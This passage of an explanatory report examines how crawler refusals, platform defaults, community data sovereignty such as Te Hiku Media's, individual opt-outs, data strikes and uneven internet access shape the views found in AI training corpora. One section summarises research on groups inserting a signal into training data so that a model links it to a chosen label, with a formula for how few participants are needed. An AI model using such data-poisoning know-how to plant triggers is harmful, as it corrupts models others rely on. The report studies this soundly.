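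The refusal rates for news outlets could change the political balance of a corpus. If neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each supplied a third of its news, and every refusal removed all of an outlet's text, 19% of the remaining news would come from neutral outlets, 37% from left-leaning outlets and 44% from right-leaning outlets.

By both measures, sites in the political middle refuse AI crawlers more often than sites at the edges. Left-leaning news outlets refuse almost five times as often as right-leaning ones, but domains with strongly Democratic and strongly Republican audiences refuse at nearly the same rate. The evidence that refusals make a corpus more partisan is therefore stronger than the evidence that they tilt it to the right.

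The difference is also recent. In September 2022, before OpenAI announced its crawler, 2.6% of domains with balanced audiences and 3.0% of the others blocked CCBot.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that in FineWeb, the English corpus described earlier, the share of tokens from domains with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They don't infer that refusals caused the rise, and they are right to be careful, because FineWeb's mix also depends on which pages Common Crawl visited and how much each site published.

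A rough calculation suggests that refusals could explain most of the rise in the partisan share of text from 27.7% to the observed 31.0%. If the rest of the text is treated as balanced, removing 7.15% of the partisan text and 18.5% of the balanced text, in line with the rates in the table, raises the partisan share to 30.4%. This assumes that the refusing sites are of average size, that they block CCBot as often as GPTBot, and that nothing else changed.

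The paper's discussion section gives quite different figures. It reports that the presence of partisan domains in corpora derived from Common Crawl rose by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between the periods before and after 2023, while that of balanced domains fell by 11.3%. If these were the only kinds of domain, the partisan share would have started at about a fifth, well below 27.7%, so the two sets of figures can't easily describe the same data. The smaller change, from the results section, is safer to use because that section gives the years and corpus compared.

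Partisan sites write about some groups of people differently from balanced sites. In a sample of sentences from FineWeb, partisan left-leaning sites paired "immigrant" with "detention" unusually often, and partisan right-leaning sites paired it with "illegal". A corpus with less text from balanced sites contains fewer sentences about immigrants that use neither framing. A later section covers whether this changes a model's answers.

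Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file, and across all working sites, with or without one, the figures are 58% and 7%. The gap grew quickly as the reputable sites' rate rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% four months later. Popularity doesn't fully explain the gap, since the two kinds of site behave alike only among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites.

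However, the difference in what crawlers can fetch from the two groups may be smaller than robots.txt files suggest. The same researchers requested each site's homepage while identifying themselves as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and were refused by 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. When they used the name of another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Almost none of the misinformation sites that refused both crawlers had a matching rule in robots.txt. Some misinformation sites that look open to AI companies in robots.txt are therefore closed to them. The researchers didn't examine any training data, so they can't say how much of either kind of site ends up in a model.

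Most websites are neither famous nor in the news business. Lawenda's study covers them better than the other studies do, because it starts from every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026. Of the 3,445,751 sites that Lawenda could reach, 1.3% refused AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of the world's most popular sites were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to refuse as other sites in the same country.

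These rates are probably too low, since Common Crawl's list misses about a third of Slovak refusals (see the previous section). Lawenda traced the shortfall to sites that block CCBot. In the random Slovak sample, these make up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it. Refusals that don't mention CCBot are about equally common in both groups.

The same problem affects any study of refusal that looks only at sites already in a corpus. An analyst who checks the robots.txt files of the sites in FineWeb will find many owners who began refusing crawlers after their sites were collected, but few who refused from the start.

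### Whose refusal is a platform default?

Many of the website owners in Lawenda's study never decided to refuse AI crawlers. Companies that host websites or online shops often write the robots.txt file for their customers, and some include a refusal by default. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. He matched files against the companies' templates and found that these defaults produced 15% to 20% of refusals on the Polish, Hungarian and German lists, 71% on the Slovak list and 78% on the Czech list.

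The Czech and Slovak figures are mostly due to one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops. Its default template allows search engines but refuses AI training. Archived copies of 25 shops suggest that Shoptet introduced the refusal in a single release in August or September 2026. Without the template, the Czech refusal rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%.

Defaults look more important in Common Crawl's lists than they are, because Shoptet's default line doesn't block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so its shops stay on the lists. In the random Slovak sample, defaults account for 30% of refusals, and files written for a single site account for 47%.

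About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carry a default refusal of AI crawlers, which is hard to see as the shopkeepers' own decision. Squarespace, which also hosts websites, offers a similar setting that customers have to switch on themselves, and 0.19% of its sites in the study use it. Differences in how much the two groups care about AI training are unlikely to explain a roughly 300-fold gap, and most people in both groups have probably never opened the setting.

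But that also means the Squarespace customers haven't agreed to anything. If a shopkeeper's silence doesn't count as a refusal when the platform blocks crawlers, it is odd to count it as permission when the platform does nothing. Treating silent sites as available is also a default, and it suits AI developers. Blocking crawlers by default can at least protect customers who would object if they knew, and customers who disagree can change the setting.

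European Union law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Lawenda reports that it remains legally open whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's reservation. The owner of a site may not be the rightholder. For example, a forum's owner can refuse crawlers on behalf of the thousands of people who wrote the posts, or allow crawlers against their wishes.

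Cloudflare has tried a middle course since July 2025 by asking the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, so these owners make the choice themselves. Lawenda recommends surveys to find out how many owners of existing sites know what their platform has chosen for them.

The balance of views in a corpus depends a good deal on who decided to refuse crawlers. When a platform refuses for all its customers, a site's absence depends on which platform it uses and has little to do with its owner's views. The absent sites are then close to missing at random, provided that the analyst records the platform, which Lawenda's templates make possible. Customers who keep the default may still differ from those who change it, but the analyst has some text from both groups if the platform's refusal is a Content Signal.

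Refusals that owners write themselves are more troublesome, because some of these owners refuse out of a belief that it is wrong to train AI on people's writing without asking. A model that learns only from sites that allow training will see fewer statements of that opinion, which makes the data missing not at random. But the effect is small if few sites refuse. Suppose half of all site owners hold this opinion, 4.3% of owners refuse, as in the random Slovak sample, and everyone who refuses holds it. Removing the refusing sites would lower the opinion's share from 50% to 47.8%, counting each site once.

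The effect on a model's values also depends on the kind of text that is blocked. Product descriptions contain few opinions about matters such as divorce, so losing every Shoptet shop would probably change a model's values little. A blogging platform's default could change them much more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that Medium announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers. That single decision covered personal essays in which people explain how they live and why.

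### How refused text still reaches models

AI companies can regain access to some of this text by licensing it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde, block the popular AI crawlers except OpenAI's because of licensing agreements. OpenAI may therefore have text that is missing from Common Crawl, and an open corpus could be more skewed than the private one behind a commercial model.

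Licensing is also selective, because a developer has good reason to negotiate with a publisher that owns decades of journalism but little reason to negotiate with a parish newsletter. Licensing can therefore restore the views of large news organisations to the data while small publishers who refused stay missing. The next section covers individuals and whole peoples who would refuse at any price, and whose views licensing can't restore.

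Old crawls still contain text from websites that later refused AI crawlers, because adding a rule to robots.txt doesn't delete pages that a crawler has already stored. OpenAI did not announce that its crawler would follow robots.txt until August 2023, after it had trained its flagship model of the time. Corpora like FineWeb combine many years of snapshots. In FineWeb-Edu, the subset that a classifier scored as educational, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 come from pages that their domains now block Common Crawl from accessing.

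Old crawls soften the effect of refusals, but less so each year. A corpus may hold a newspaper's articles up to 2023 and nothing since. The model can learn what the paper's writers thought about marriage or drug laws then, but it has no direct evidence of how their views have changed. The old crawls don't help at all with subjects that became controversial only recently.

Blocked text can also reach training data through copies, because a block covers only the site's own address. Readers paste paragraphs into forums, and other sites republish whole articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a less obvious route, through site owners who block GPTBot but not the separate crawler that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it. The page's text may then appear in the user's conversation, and a company that trains on conversations could train on that text too. People copy what they find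 worth repeating, so copies are more likely to restore a famous columnist's views than those of people who wrote to the letters page.

Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. Two 2025 studies that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but in June 2024 the press reported that Perplexity's crawler did not. The next month, 26 reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample went from allowing Perplexity's crawler partial access to refusing it altogether. Ignoring robots.txt makes a corpus more complete, and in that narrow sense less biased, but it overrides the people who refused.

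Some site owners refuse crawlers in their terms of service, which crawlers can't easily read. Longpre and colleagues found that such terms restricted 45% of the text in C4, an older corpus derived from Common Crawl, while robots.txt restricted 5%. Lawenda looked for terms that specifically refuse text mining or AI training and found them on fewer than one site in a thousand. The two results aren't directly comparable, because C4's text comes disproportionately from large sites and terms can restrict crawling without mentioning AI. If developers began to follow terms of service as well as robots.txt, several times as much text could be missing.

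### What honouring refusals costs a model

In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a family of open language models. Its developers checked which sites refused AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from the training data, including pages crawled before the sites began refusing. This cut the English tokens by about 8% and the tokens in other languages by about 4%.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers affects a model's abilities. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), some with data from those sites and some without it. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but in specialised fields such as biomedical research, models did worse when the data left out the major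 publishers. These models are tiny by current standards, and many more sites may have refused since January 2025.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in the educational quality of FineWeb and found a slight improvement. The share of its tokens that would qualify for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% from 2022 onward.

These results concern the amount of text and what models can do with it. None of them measures values, and a model could keep all its general knowledge while its answers about right and wrong changed. The arithmetic of missing data gives some idea of the possible size. If a share r of the text disappears, the share of the text that endorses a norm changes by

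change = r/(1 − r) × (support in all the text − support in the missing text)

Suppose 65% of a corpus endorses a norm and refusals remove 8% of the text, as with Apertus. If half of the missing text endorses the norm, support in the remaining text rises by 1.3 percentage points. If none of it does, support rises by 5.7 points. Refusals at the level of early 2025 therefore have a fairly small effect on averages over a whole corpus.

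Single subjects can be skewed more than the whole corpus, because refusals are concentrated in the news. If half the text on a subject came from sites that refuse, the same difference between 65% and 50% would raise support by 15 points. A dispute that only a few newspapers covered could easily lose half its text, even though the corpus as a whole lost only a twelfth.

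## Communities and individuals who withhold data by choice

When a website refuses AI crawlers, its owner decides for everyone who has written there. Individuals and some communities also choose to withhold their own data. These refusals rarely leave a public record like a robots.txt file, and they are more likely than a shop platform's default setting to depend on the beliefs of the people whose data is missing.

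### Data that a people governs together

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of spoken te reo Māori, the Māori language, recorded over more than 30 years, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Transcribing interviews with elders by hand was slow, so staff built speech-recognition software for the language. Technology companies then tried to buy the rights, but Te Hiku refused, Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku said that outsiders had beaten the language out of his people's grandparents, "and now they want to sell our language back to us as a service."

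*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes the licence Te Hiku wrote for its data. The licence takes its name from kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the speakers and their descendants, and doesn't claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and Te Hiku decides according to Māori custom. Any benefit has to go back to the people the data came from.

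Te Hiku gives several reasons for not publishing everything. Outsiders have exploited Indigenous knowledge for centuries without consent or payment. Most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so open release would mainly help others. Uploading recordings to a large platform has a similar effect. Google's terms, for example, let the company create derivative works from uploads, and this may include training models.

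Te Hiku's contributors were willing to provide speech for machine learning, but their consent depended on who would hold the data and for what purpose. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud under the licence and supplied over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

Te Hiku's approach is part of a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that Indigenous peoples have rights over data about themselves, their lands and their ways of life. The movement's best-known rules are the CARE principles, which began as a draft at a 2018 workshop in Botswana. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, explain the four principles:

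- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide the rules for its use, including when someone else holds it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should build respectful relationships with the communities it came from, and help them develop their own skills.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first, and they should be the ones to assess harms and benefits.

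The workshop wrote CARE to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A recording on a public website may meet every FAIR requirement even if no one asked the speaker's community about its use.

A guardian's refusal to share data can achieve little on its own when developers can find the same language elsewhere. Te Hiku could withhold its elders' interviews, but OpenAI still had te reo Māori audio from the web to train Whisper, its 2022 speech-recognition model. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, more than Te Hiku's whole archive, as Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded for Te Hiku's language project in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*.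 They ask where the Indigenous data came from and who gave the developers the right to build on it (quoted in Willison 2023).

Collective refusal has a different statistical effect from individual refusal. Shedlock, interviewed by The Spinoff, describes information about a family or tribe as inherently collective, so no single member can own it. If a community withholds an archive on those grounds, it withholds the speech of members who would have agreed to share as well as those who would have objected, and analysts have no recordings from the archive to reweight. When individuals refuse one by one, the members who mind sharing least remain in the data.

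### How individuals withhold

Since 2025, Meta has trained models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the European Union unless they object. ChatGPT has a setting that keeps a user's future chats out of training. The absence of these chats matters mostly for post-training, where developers can use chats to learn which answers people like. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people refuse, or who they are.

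Probably few individuals withhold their data, because people seldom change defaults. In Lawenda's study, refusals that site owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites. Individuals may differ from site owners, but they have even less reason to read the settings.

Few refusals don't mean that most people agree to AI training on their data. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they were informed and had the choice. One interviewee, Maddie, realised that her public research blogs were probably training data and that she had no say. Another, Sabrina, objected to anyone treating her continued work in an online community as consent. Data from people like them is still in the corpus, which makes it more representative than it would be if developers asked everyone for consent first.

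Some people delete their posts, which keeps the text out of training data if they do it before a crawler copies it. After that, the text can stay in old crawls and in models already trained on it. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that the effect of deletion as a protest depends on how well regulation can force companies to retrain or delete their models. It is also hard to know how much has been deleted. Tech Policy Press' *Balancing the needs of social media research* recommends that platforms disclose metadata about deleted posts, so that researchers can at least track what public content has disappeared.

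Some people move their conversations to private groups, which public crawlers can't collect. In the crawled data, a family that argues about marriage in a closed chat looks the same as a family that never discusses it. The gap is harder to notice when some of these people still post in public, since they may share holiday photographs there but keep their opinions on religion for the private group.

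### Who refuses

The best evidence comes from researchers who ask survey respondents for access to their social media accounts. *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?*, by Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues, combines six election surveys from five countries, conducted between 2020 and 2024. Of the 26,756 respondents, 29% used X (formerly Twitter), and 71% of those users agreed to share their accounts.

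| Survey | Share who used X | Share of users who consented |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | 40% | 73% |
| Germany, 2021 | 16% | 75% |
| France, 2022 | 23% | 75% |
| Poland, 2023 | 16% | 77% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 38% | 71% |
| United States, 2024 | 40% | 64% |

Users who consented were on average younger, less attentive to politics and less worried about privacy than those who refused. Concern about privacy also made people less likely to use X, so it removed them from the data at two stages.

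These patterns vary by country and year. In Germany, neither privacy concern nor political attention had a statistically significant link to consent. In the United States, privacy concern became a significant predictor of refusal only in 2024, while the effects of age and political attention disappeared. An adjustment based on one country or year could therefore be wrong for another. The surveys also measured consent to academic research, and people might be more or less willing to let a company train a model on their data.

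In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied consent to AI training. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects an offered share of some money. Some participants could choose whether their decisions would train an AI, and could read about how the AI would use those decisions. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

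Rejecting an unfair offer expresses a view about fairness, so the same consent form can produce data that reflects different values depending on how many people read it. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the information in the form changed behaviour among those who engaged with it, but people who choose to read it may already care more about fairness. The participants were also playing a game, and people might act differently when writing posts.

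Health records offer a looser analogy. Patients in England can use the national data opt-out to keep their confidential records out of research and planning. By 2022, about one in 20 had done so. More than a million of them opted out in the summer of 2021, after the health service announced a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. Distrust of the plan is a more likely cause of the surge than patients' age or health, which can't have changed much in one summer. The analogy is limited because medical records contain diagnoses rather than opinions, and a patient who distrusts a government database may still be happy to post online.

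Most studies of refusal are limited because refusers can also refuse to take part. *Taste for Privacy* (2026), a study of students at one American university, warns that its participants may care less about privacy than other people, since they agreed to give researchers personal information. Gaughan and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they have survey answers from people who then refused to share their accounts, but they have no data from people who refused the survey.

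### When the refusal is itself a view

A woman who thinks companies shouldn't use what people say without asking might, for that reason, opt out of training and talk to her family in a private group. The corpus then lacks her writing, including any posts in which she would have expressed that opinion. Her data are missing not at random, because the opinion itself led her to withhold them. Giving more weight to other women of her age and region wouldn't restore the opinion, because the women who remain are less likely to share it.

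Suppose half of a population is very concerned about privacy. Of these people, 25% use a platform, and 64% of those users consent to sharing their data. Among everyone else, 33% use it, and 78% of those users consent. Overall use and consent are then close to the averages in Gaughan and colleagues' surveys. Because the differences in use and consent compound, only 38% of the people in the resulting data are very concerned about privacy, compared with 50% of the population.

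Religious or customary limits on sharing knowledge can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues quote a Smithsonian Institution policy on sensitive material, some of which belongs to particular clans or requires a certain level of knowledge to view and understand. A community that follows such a rule believes that not everyone should know everything. If its members comply, the corpus lacks both the restricted knowledge and many examples of people treating knowledge as restricted. The remaining training text comes mostly from writers who thought it acceptable to publish.

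Refusal also removes people's views on other subjects. If people who distrust technology companies also tend to be stricter about raising children, their refusal makes the corpus more permissive on that subject. Refusal doesn't change the balance of views that are unrelated to the reasons for refusing.

Opposition to AI is a more complicated case because some of AI's strongest opponents write about it constantly. Artists who object to AI training publish essays, and journalists quote them. People who write more contribute more tokens to a corpus, so a few hundred prolific critics could outweigh millions of people who quietly opted out. Refusals still make the share of text that opposes AI training lower than it would be if nobody had refused, but that share could be higher or lower than the share of people who oppose it.

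Surveys in several countries provide direct evidence that people concerned about privacy refuse more often to share their data. The claim that their absence affects what models learn about privacy is mostly inference. No study appears to have compared what refusers would have written with what remains in a training corpus, or to have shown that their absence changed a model's answers about privacy. Testing this would require refusers who let researchers, but not AI companies, read their posts, and those who agreed might be less concerned about privacy than those who declined.

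### Withholding as leverage

Some people withhold data to put pressure on a company. Supporters call this a data strike. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated such strikes against a system that recommends films. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen users from a dataset of a million ratings by 6,040 people, trained the system on the rest, and checked how well it picked out films that users had rated at least four stars out of five. Strikers could still use the system, but it gave them the same recommendations as any new visitor.

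When 30% of users joined a data strike, the system lost about half the benefit of personalised recommendations. With a dataset 20 times as large, it lost 37%. Vincent and colleagues consider 30% participation realistic, because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some point boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. That seems optimistic, because joining one boycott is easier than staying in a data strike.

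Most of the loss in the larger dataset fell on the strikers themselves, who no longer received personalised recommendations. Users who didn't strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset, because the larger one had more people with tastes like theirs. Language model pretraining is closer to the non-strikers' situation, because it doesn't depend on any one user's data and the corpus is enormous. A data strike by a random 30% of writers would probably do little damage.

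Strikes by similar people tended to do the most harm to others like them. When half of the women went on strike, recommendations got worse by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else, a ratio of about four to one. For users under 18, the ratio was nine to one. Artists were an exception, since a strike by half of them slightly improved recommendations for the rest. These results concern taste in films, not moral values, but the same mechanism could apply to language models, so that when half of a small community withholds its writing, the other half is most likely to get worse answers.

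People can also change their data instead of withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that agree to insert a signal, such as an unusual character, into the data they give a company. The researchers trained a language model on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers to label each one with skills. A group that could change both the résumés and their labels needed fewer than 100 résumés to make the model link the signal to a chosen skill almost every time. If members could change only the text, they needed a few hundred.

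Their theory explains why so few are enough. For an ideal classifier and a group that can change labels, the share of participants needed is at most

critical share = Δξ / (Δξ + 1 − S)

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and S is the success rate the group wants. Δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label when the signal is present. Suppose one ordinary document in 10,000 contains the signal, Δ is 1, and the group wants to succeed 90% of the time. The group then needs to make up only 0.1% of the population.

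A small group would find it much harder to change a model's values than to teach it a secret code. To change the model's default opinion, the group would have to use an ordinary question about marriage or religion as its signal, and many other people also write about those subjects. If half of the ordinary data contained the signal, the formula would guarantee 90% success only for a group making up 83% of the population.

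Both sets of experiments leave out the difficulty of organising people, because the researchers altered the data themselves. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that participants' mistakes, especially in labels, weaken a campaign, so organisers may do better with a small, careful group than a large one. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points to free-riding, where people benefit from a campaign without taking part. Real movements also tend to split into several groups with different aims and methods, as Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*.

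### Honouring refusal or representing the group

Some people think developers must honour a refusal even if the model then misrepresents the people who refused. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes an argument about the Hawaiian language that communities should decide whether and how others use data that came from them. A right to refuse would mean little if it lapsed whenever a developer had a good use for the data. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) adds that agreeing to AI training can reduce people's freedom later, because the systems may restrict their choices or produce imitations that affect how others see them. A more accurate model of a community is therefore not always good for that community, since a model that reproduces an elder's way of speaking more accurately can also impersonate him more convincingly.

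Others object that refusal also affects people who didn't refuse. A teenager in a strict church might want models to reflect members like her, while the church's leaders refuse for everyone. A nurse who asks a model about a patient's customs may get an answer based on novels by outsiders. Te Hiku acknowledges that when people withhold knowledge to protect it, their own community may lose access too, which stops the knowledge from passing between generations. In the Far North tribes, 84% of members live outside the region.

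Māori technologists emphasize different goals. Amber Craig wants data to stay in Māori hands and away from companies that "don't care about us", as Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. Dan Te Whenua Walker argues that Māori need to help shape AI and not just consume it (Tukaki, 2026, *Who Owns the Future?*). These goals are compatible, and Te Hiku pursues both by building its own models from data it controls.

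Defenders of refusal can reasonably reply to the nurse's case that the developer chose to let the model answer with poor evidence, and could instead have it admit the gap or suggest asking the patient. Critics can answer that these responses work only when a question mentions the community, so they don't change the model's default answers.

The critics are right about default answers, but their point is a weak reason to take a small community's data. As with the Amish, adding the community's text in proportion to its numbers would barely change the default, so it would lose control of its data for almost no gain in representation. The argument is stronger when many individuals refuse for similar reasons, because their combined absence can shift the average. Even then, a developer could ask a sample of them what they think without training on everything they have written.

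The teenager's case is harder, because honouring her leaders' refusal may silence her. The CARE principles give authority to Indigenous nations and communities but don't specify what a community owes to members who disagree. If she wants to publish her own experiences, her leaders' refusal seems a poor reason to exclude them from training data. It is a better reason to exclude a recording of a church meeting, where other people spoke too.

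Communities that withhold data can also still publish their views. Te Hiku keeps its recordings under guardianship, but it explained its reasons in a journal article that anyone can read online, in English with a glossary of Māori terms. A model can learn from that article why some people object to open data, without being trained on any recordings of elders.

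## People offline, small languages and text removed by filters

Most people who are missing from training text never chose to be left out, unlike Te Hiku, which kept its recordings out of other people's models, and some social media users, who refused researchers' requests for their posts. Many have no internet connection, and many others are online but publish nothing. Some write in languages with few web pages, or publish pages that a developer's filter later discards.

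### Two billion people offline

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion don't, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026).

| Group | Share using the internet, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
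| Rural residents | 63% |
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |

Regions differ almost as much as income groups. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use in 2025 at 88% to 93% in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet countries), 77% in Asia and the Pacific, 70% in the Arab states and 36% in Africa. Africa's share of the world's internet users was therefore about half its share of the world's people. Africa also has the lowest average score on ITU's 2026 connectivity index, 59 out of 100 compared with Europe's 93, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain*.

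All these figures are estimates, and ITU revises them as it gets better data. Its estimate of the share of people online in low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the 2026 edition, and part of that rise may be a correction to earlier estimates.

Few people who are offline live out of range of a mobile network. Networks of at least 3G standard reach 97% of the world's population, so lack of coverage can explain at most about an eighth of the 24% who are offline. Cost is a more likely reason in poor countries. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide.

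Leaving out people who are offline may change a world average less than their number suggests. ITU's rates imply that rural people make up about a third of the population and about a quarter of internet users. Suppose 70% of urban people and 40% of rural people endorse a norm, and the internet users in each group are typical of it. Excluding everyone offline would raise measured support by only about 1.6 percentage points.

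The problem is much larger if the target population is that of a poor country. Where 68% of people are offline, Manski's bounds on average opinion are 68 points wide, even if everyone online publishes their views. People online there are also likely to be younger, richer and more urban than those offline, so their views are not a reliable guide to where the true average falls within the bounds.

### Online without writing

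Someone can watch videos, read the news and send voice messages every day without writing anything that a web crawl would collect. Far fewer people publish online than use the internet, and those who publish can also differ from the wider population.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the sources that developers of early language models treated as examples of good writing, including Wikipedia. A relatively small number of people write most of Wikipedia, although anyone can edit it. Its editors are disproportionately men, and relatively few come from rural areas.

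OpenWebText, another of these sources, imitates the training data of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It contains pages shared on the discussion site Reddit and upvoted by at least three users. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. The gap between men and women in internet use is far smaller, so statistics on who is online would not have shown this imbalance.

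Organisations also publish much of the web. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creator, and classified 7.7 million of the creators as organisations and 2.6 million as individuals. Readers of a plumbing company's site may learn what its owner considers polite to customers, but they are unlikely to learn what he thinks about divorce.

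Even in a country where nearly everyone is online, only a few people may write the text that ends up in a corpus. Low participation alone need not bias the average, but with so few writers, it is harder to defend the assumption that they are typical of their community.

### How much text each language has

A language's share of the web can differ greatly from its share of the world's speakers. The table gives approximate figures for 2025 and includes second-language speakers.

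| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's people who speak it |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 43% | about 18% |
| Hindi | about 0.2% | about 7% |
| Bengali | about 0.1% | about 3% |

Per speaker, English has around 80 times as much text as Hindi. This is partly because many Hindi speakers write online in English, or write Hindi in Latin letters, which software may not recognise as Hindi. The views of those who write in English can still enter a corpus, but Indians who write comfortably in English tend to have more education than those who don't, so they don't represent Hindi speakers in general.

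Developers have often trained models on data with an even larger share of English than the web has. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite an estimate that English makes up 50% to 60% of web content. They report that it made up about 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 90% for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

English training data also skews toward American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counted how often each appeared in six pretraining corpora. American forms made up between 73% and 87% of the matches. Across 21 post-training datasets, they made up 76% of matches overall and a majority in every dataset. Schools and newspapers in countries such as India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British conventions, so writers from these countries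 probably contribute less of the English in training data than their numbers would suggest.

Spelling is only a rough clue to where a text comes from, and it is not direct evidence of the writer's values. Still, it shows that a corpus can hold trillions of words of English while most of the world's English speakers contribute little of it. Researchers need more than a language label to find out which countries the text comes from.

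### Sorting the web by region

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, September 2026) added region labels to the English FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb2, which together hold 30.9 billion documents.

The researchers' software uses only a page's web address. The steps run in a fixed order, and the first one that gives a region decides the label:

1. Check the address for an explicit regional setting.
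2. Look up the site, or part of the site, in a table of 1.3 million entries that the researchers built from earlier crawls.
3. Look for a regional clue elsewhere in the address.
4. Use the country ending, such as .ke for Kenya.

This identified a region for 25.6% of the documents. More than a third of the region labels came from the country ending of the web address alone. The region with the most text had over 100 times as much as the region with the least.

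The differences are far larger when documents are counted by both country and language. The corpora hold 1.33 billion documents labelled as English from the United Kingdom, or about 19 per inhabitant. They hold 3.0 million labelled as Bosnian from Bosnia and Herzegovina, or about one per inhabitant. Malawi has more than 20 million people, and Chichewa is its most widely spoken language, but only 546 documents are labelled as Chichewa from Malawi, or about one for every 40,000 inhabitants.

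A label like this shows which country a page's address is associated with, but not where the author lives, whom the page is for, or which community the author belongs to. For example, a British charity's page on a Kenyan address counts as Kenyan, and a Kenyan's diary on a .com address may get no label.

Al Ghussin and colleagues checked samples of their labels against the location of each page's server and the region declared in the page's code. Of the labels they were most confident in, 41% matched the declared region and 22% matched the server's country. Of the least certain labels from their table, only 10% matched the declared region. These checks are weak, since a server in France can deliver an Egyptian recipe, but they give good reason to treat the labels as rough.

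The unlabelled documents are a bigger problem for estimating a country's share of the text. Documents labelled as British English make up 4.3% of the total, but another 74.4% have no region label. Even if every label is right, the true British share could be anywhere from 4.3% to 78.7%. The upper figure is implausible, but the labels alone can't exclude it. The labelled documents aren't a random sample either, because sites with a country-code ending are much easier to label than sites ending in .com.

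Region labels are more useful for finding places with hardly any text, but sampling can create false gaps. An early version of the analysis used only about one in fifty of the English documents, and the Caribbean appeared to have almost no text on any cultural subject. The gap disappeared when the researchers used all the English documents, because most Caribbean pages were in English.

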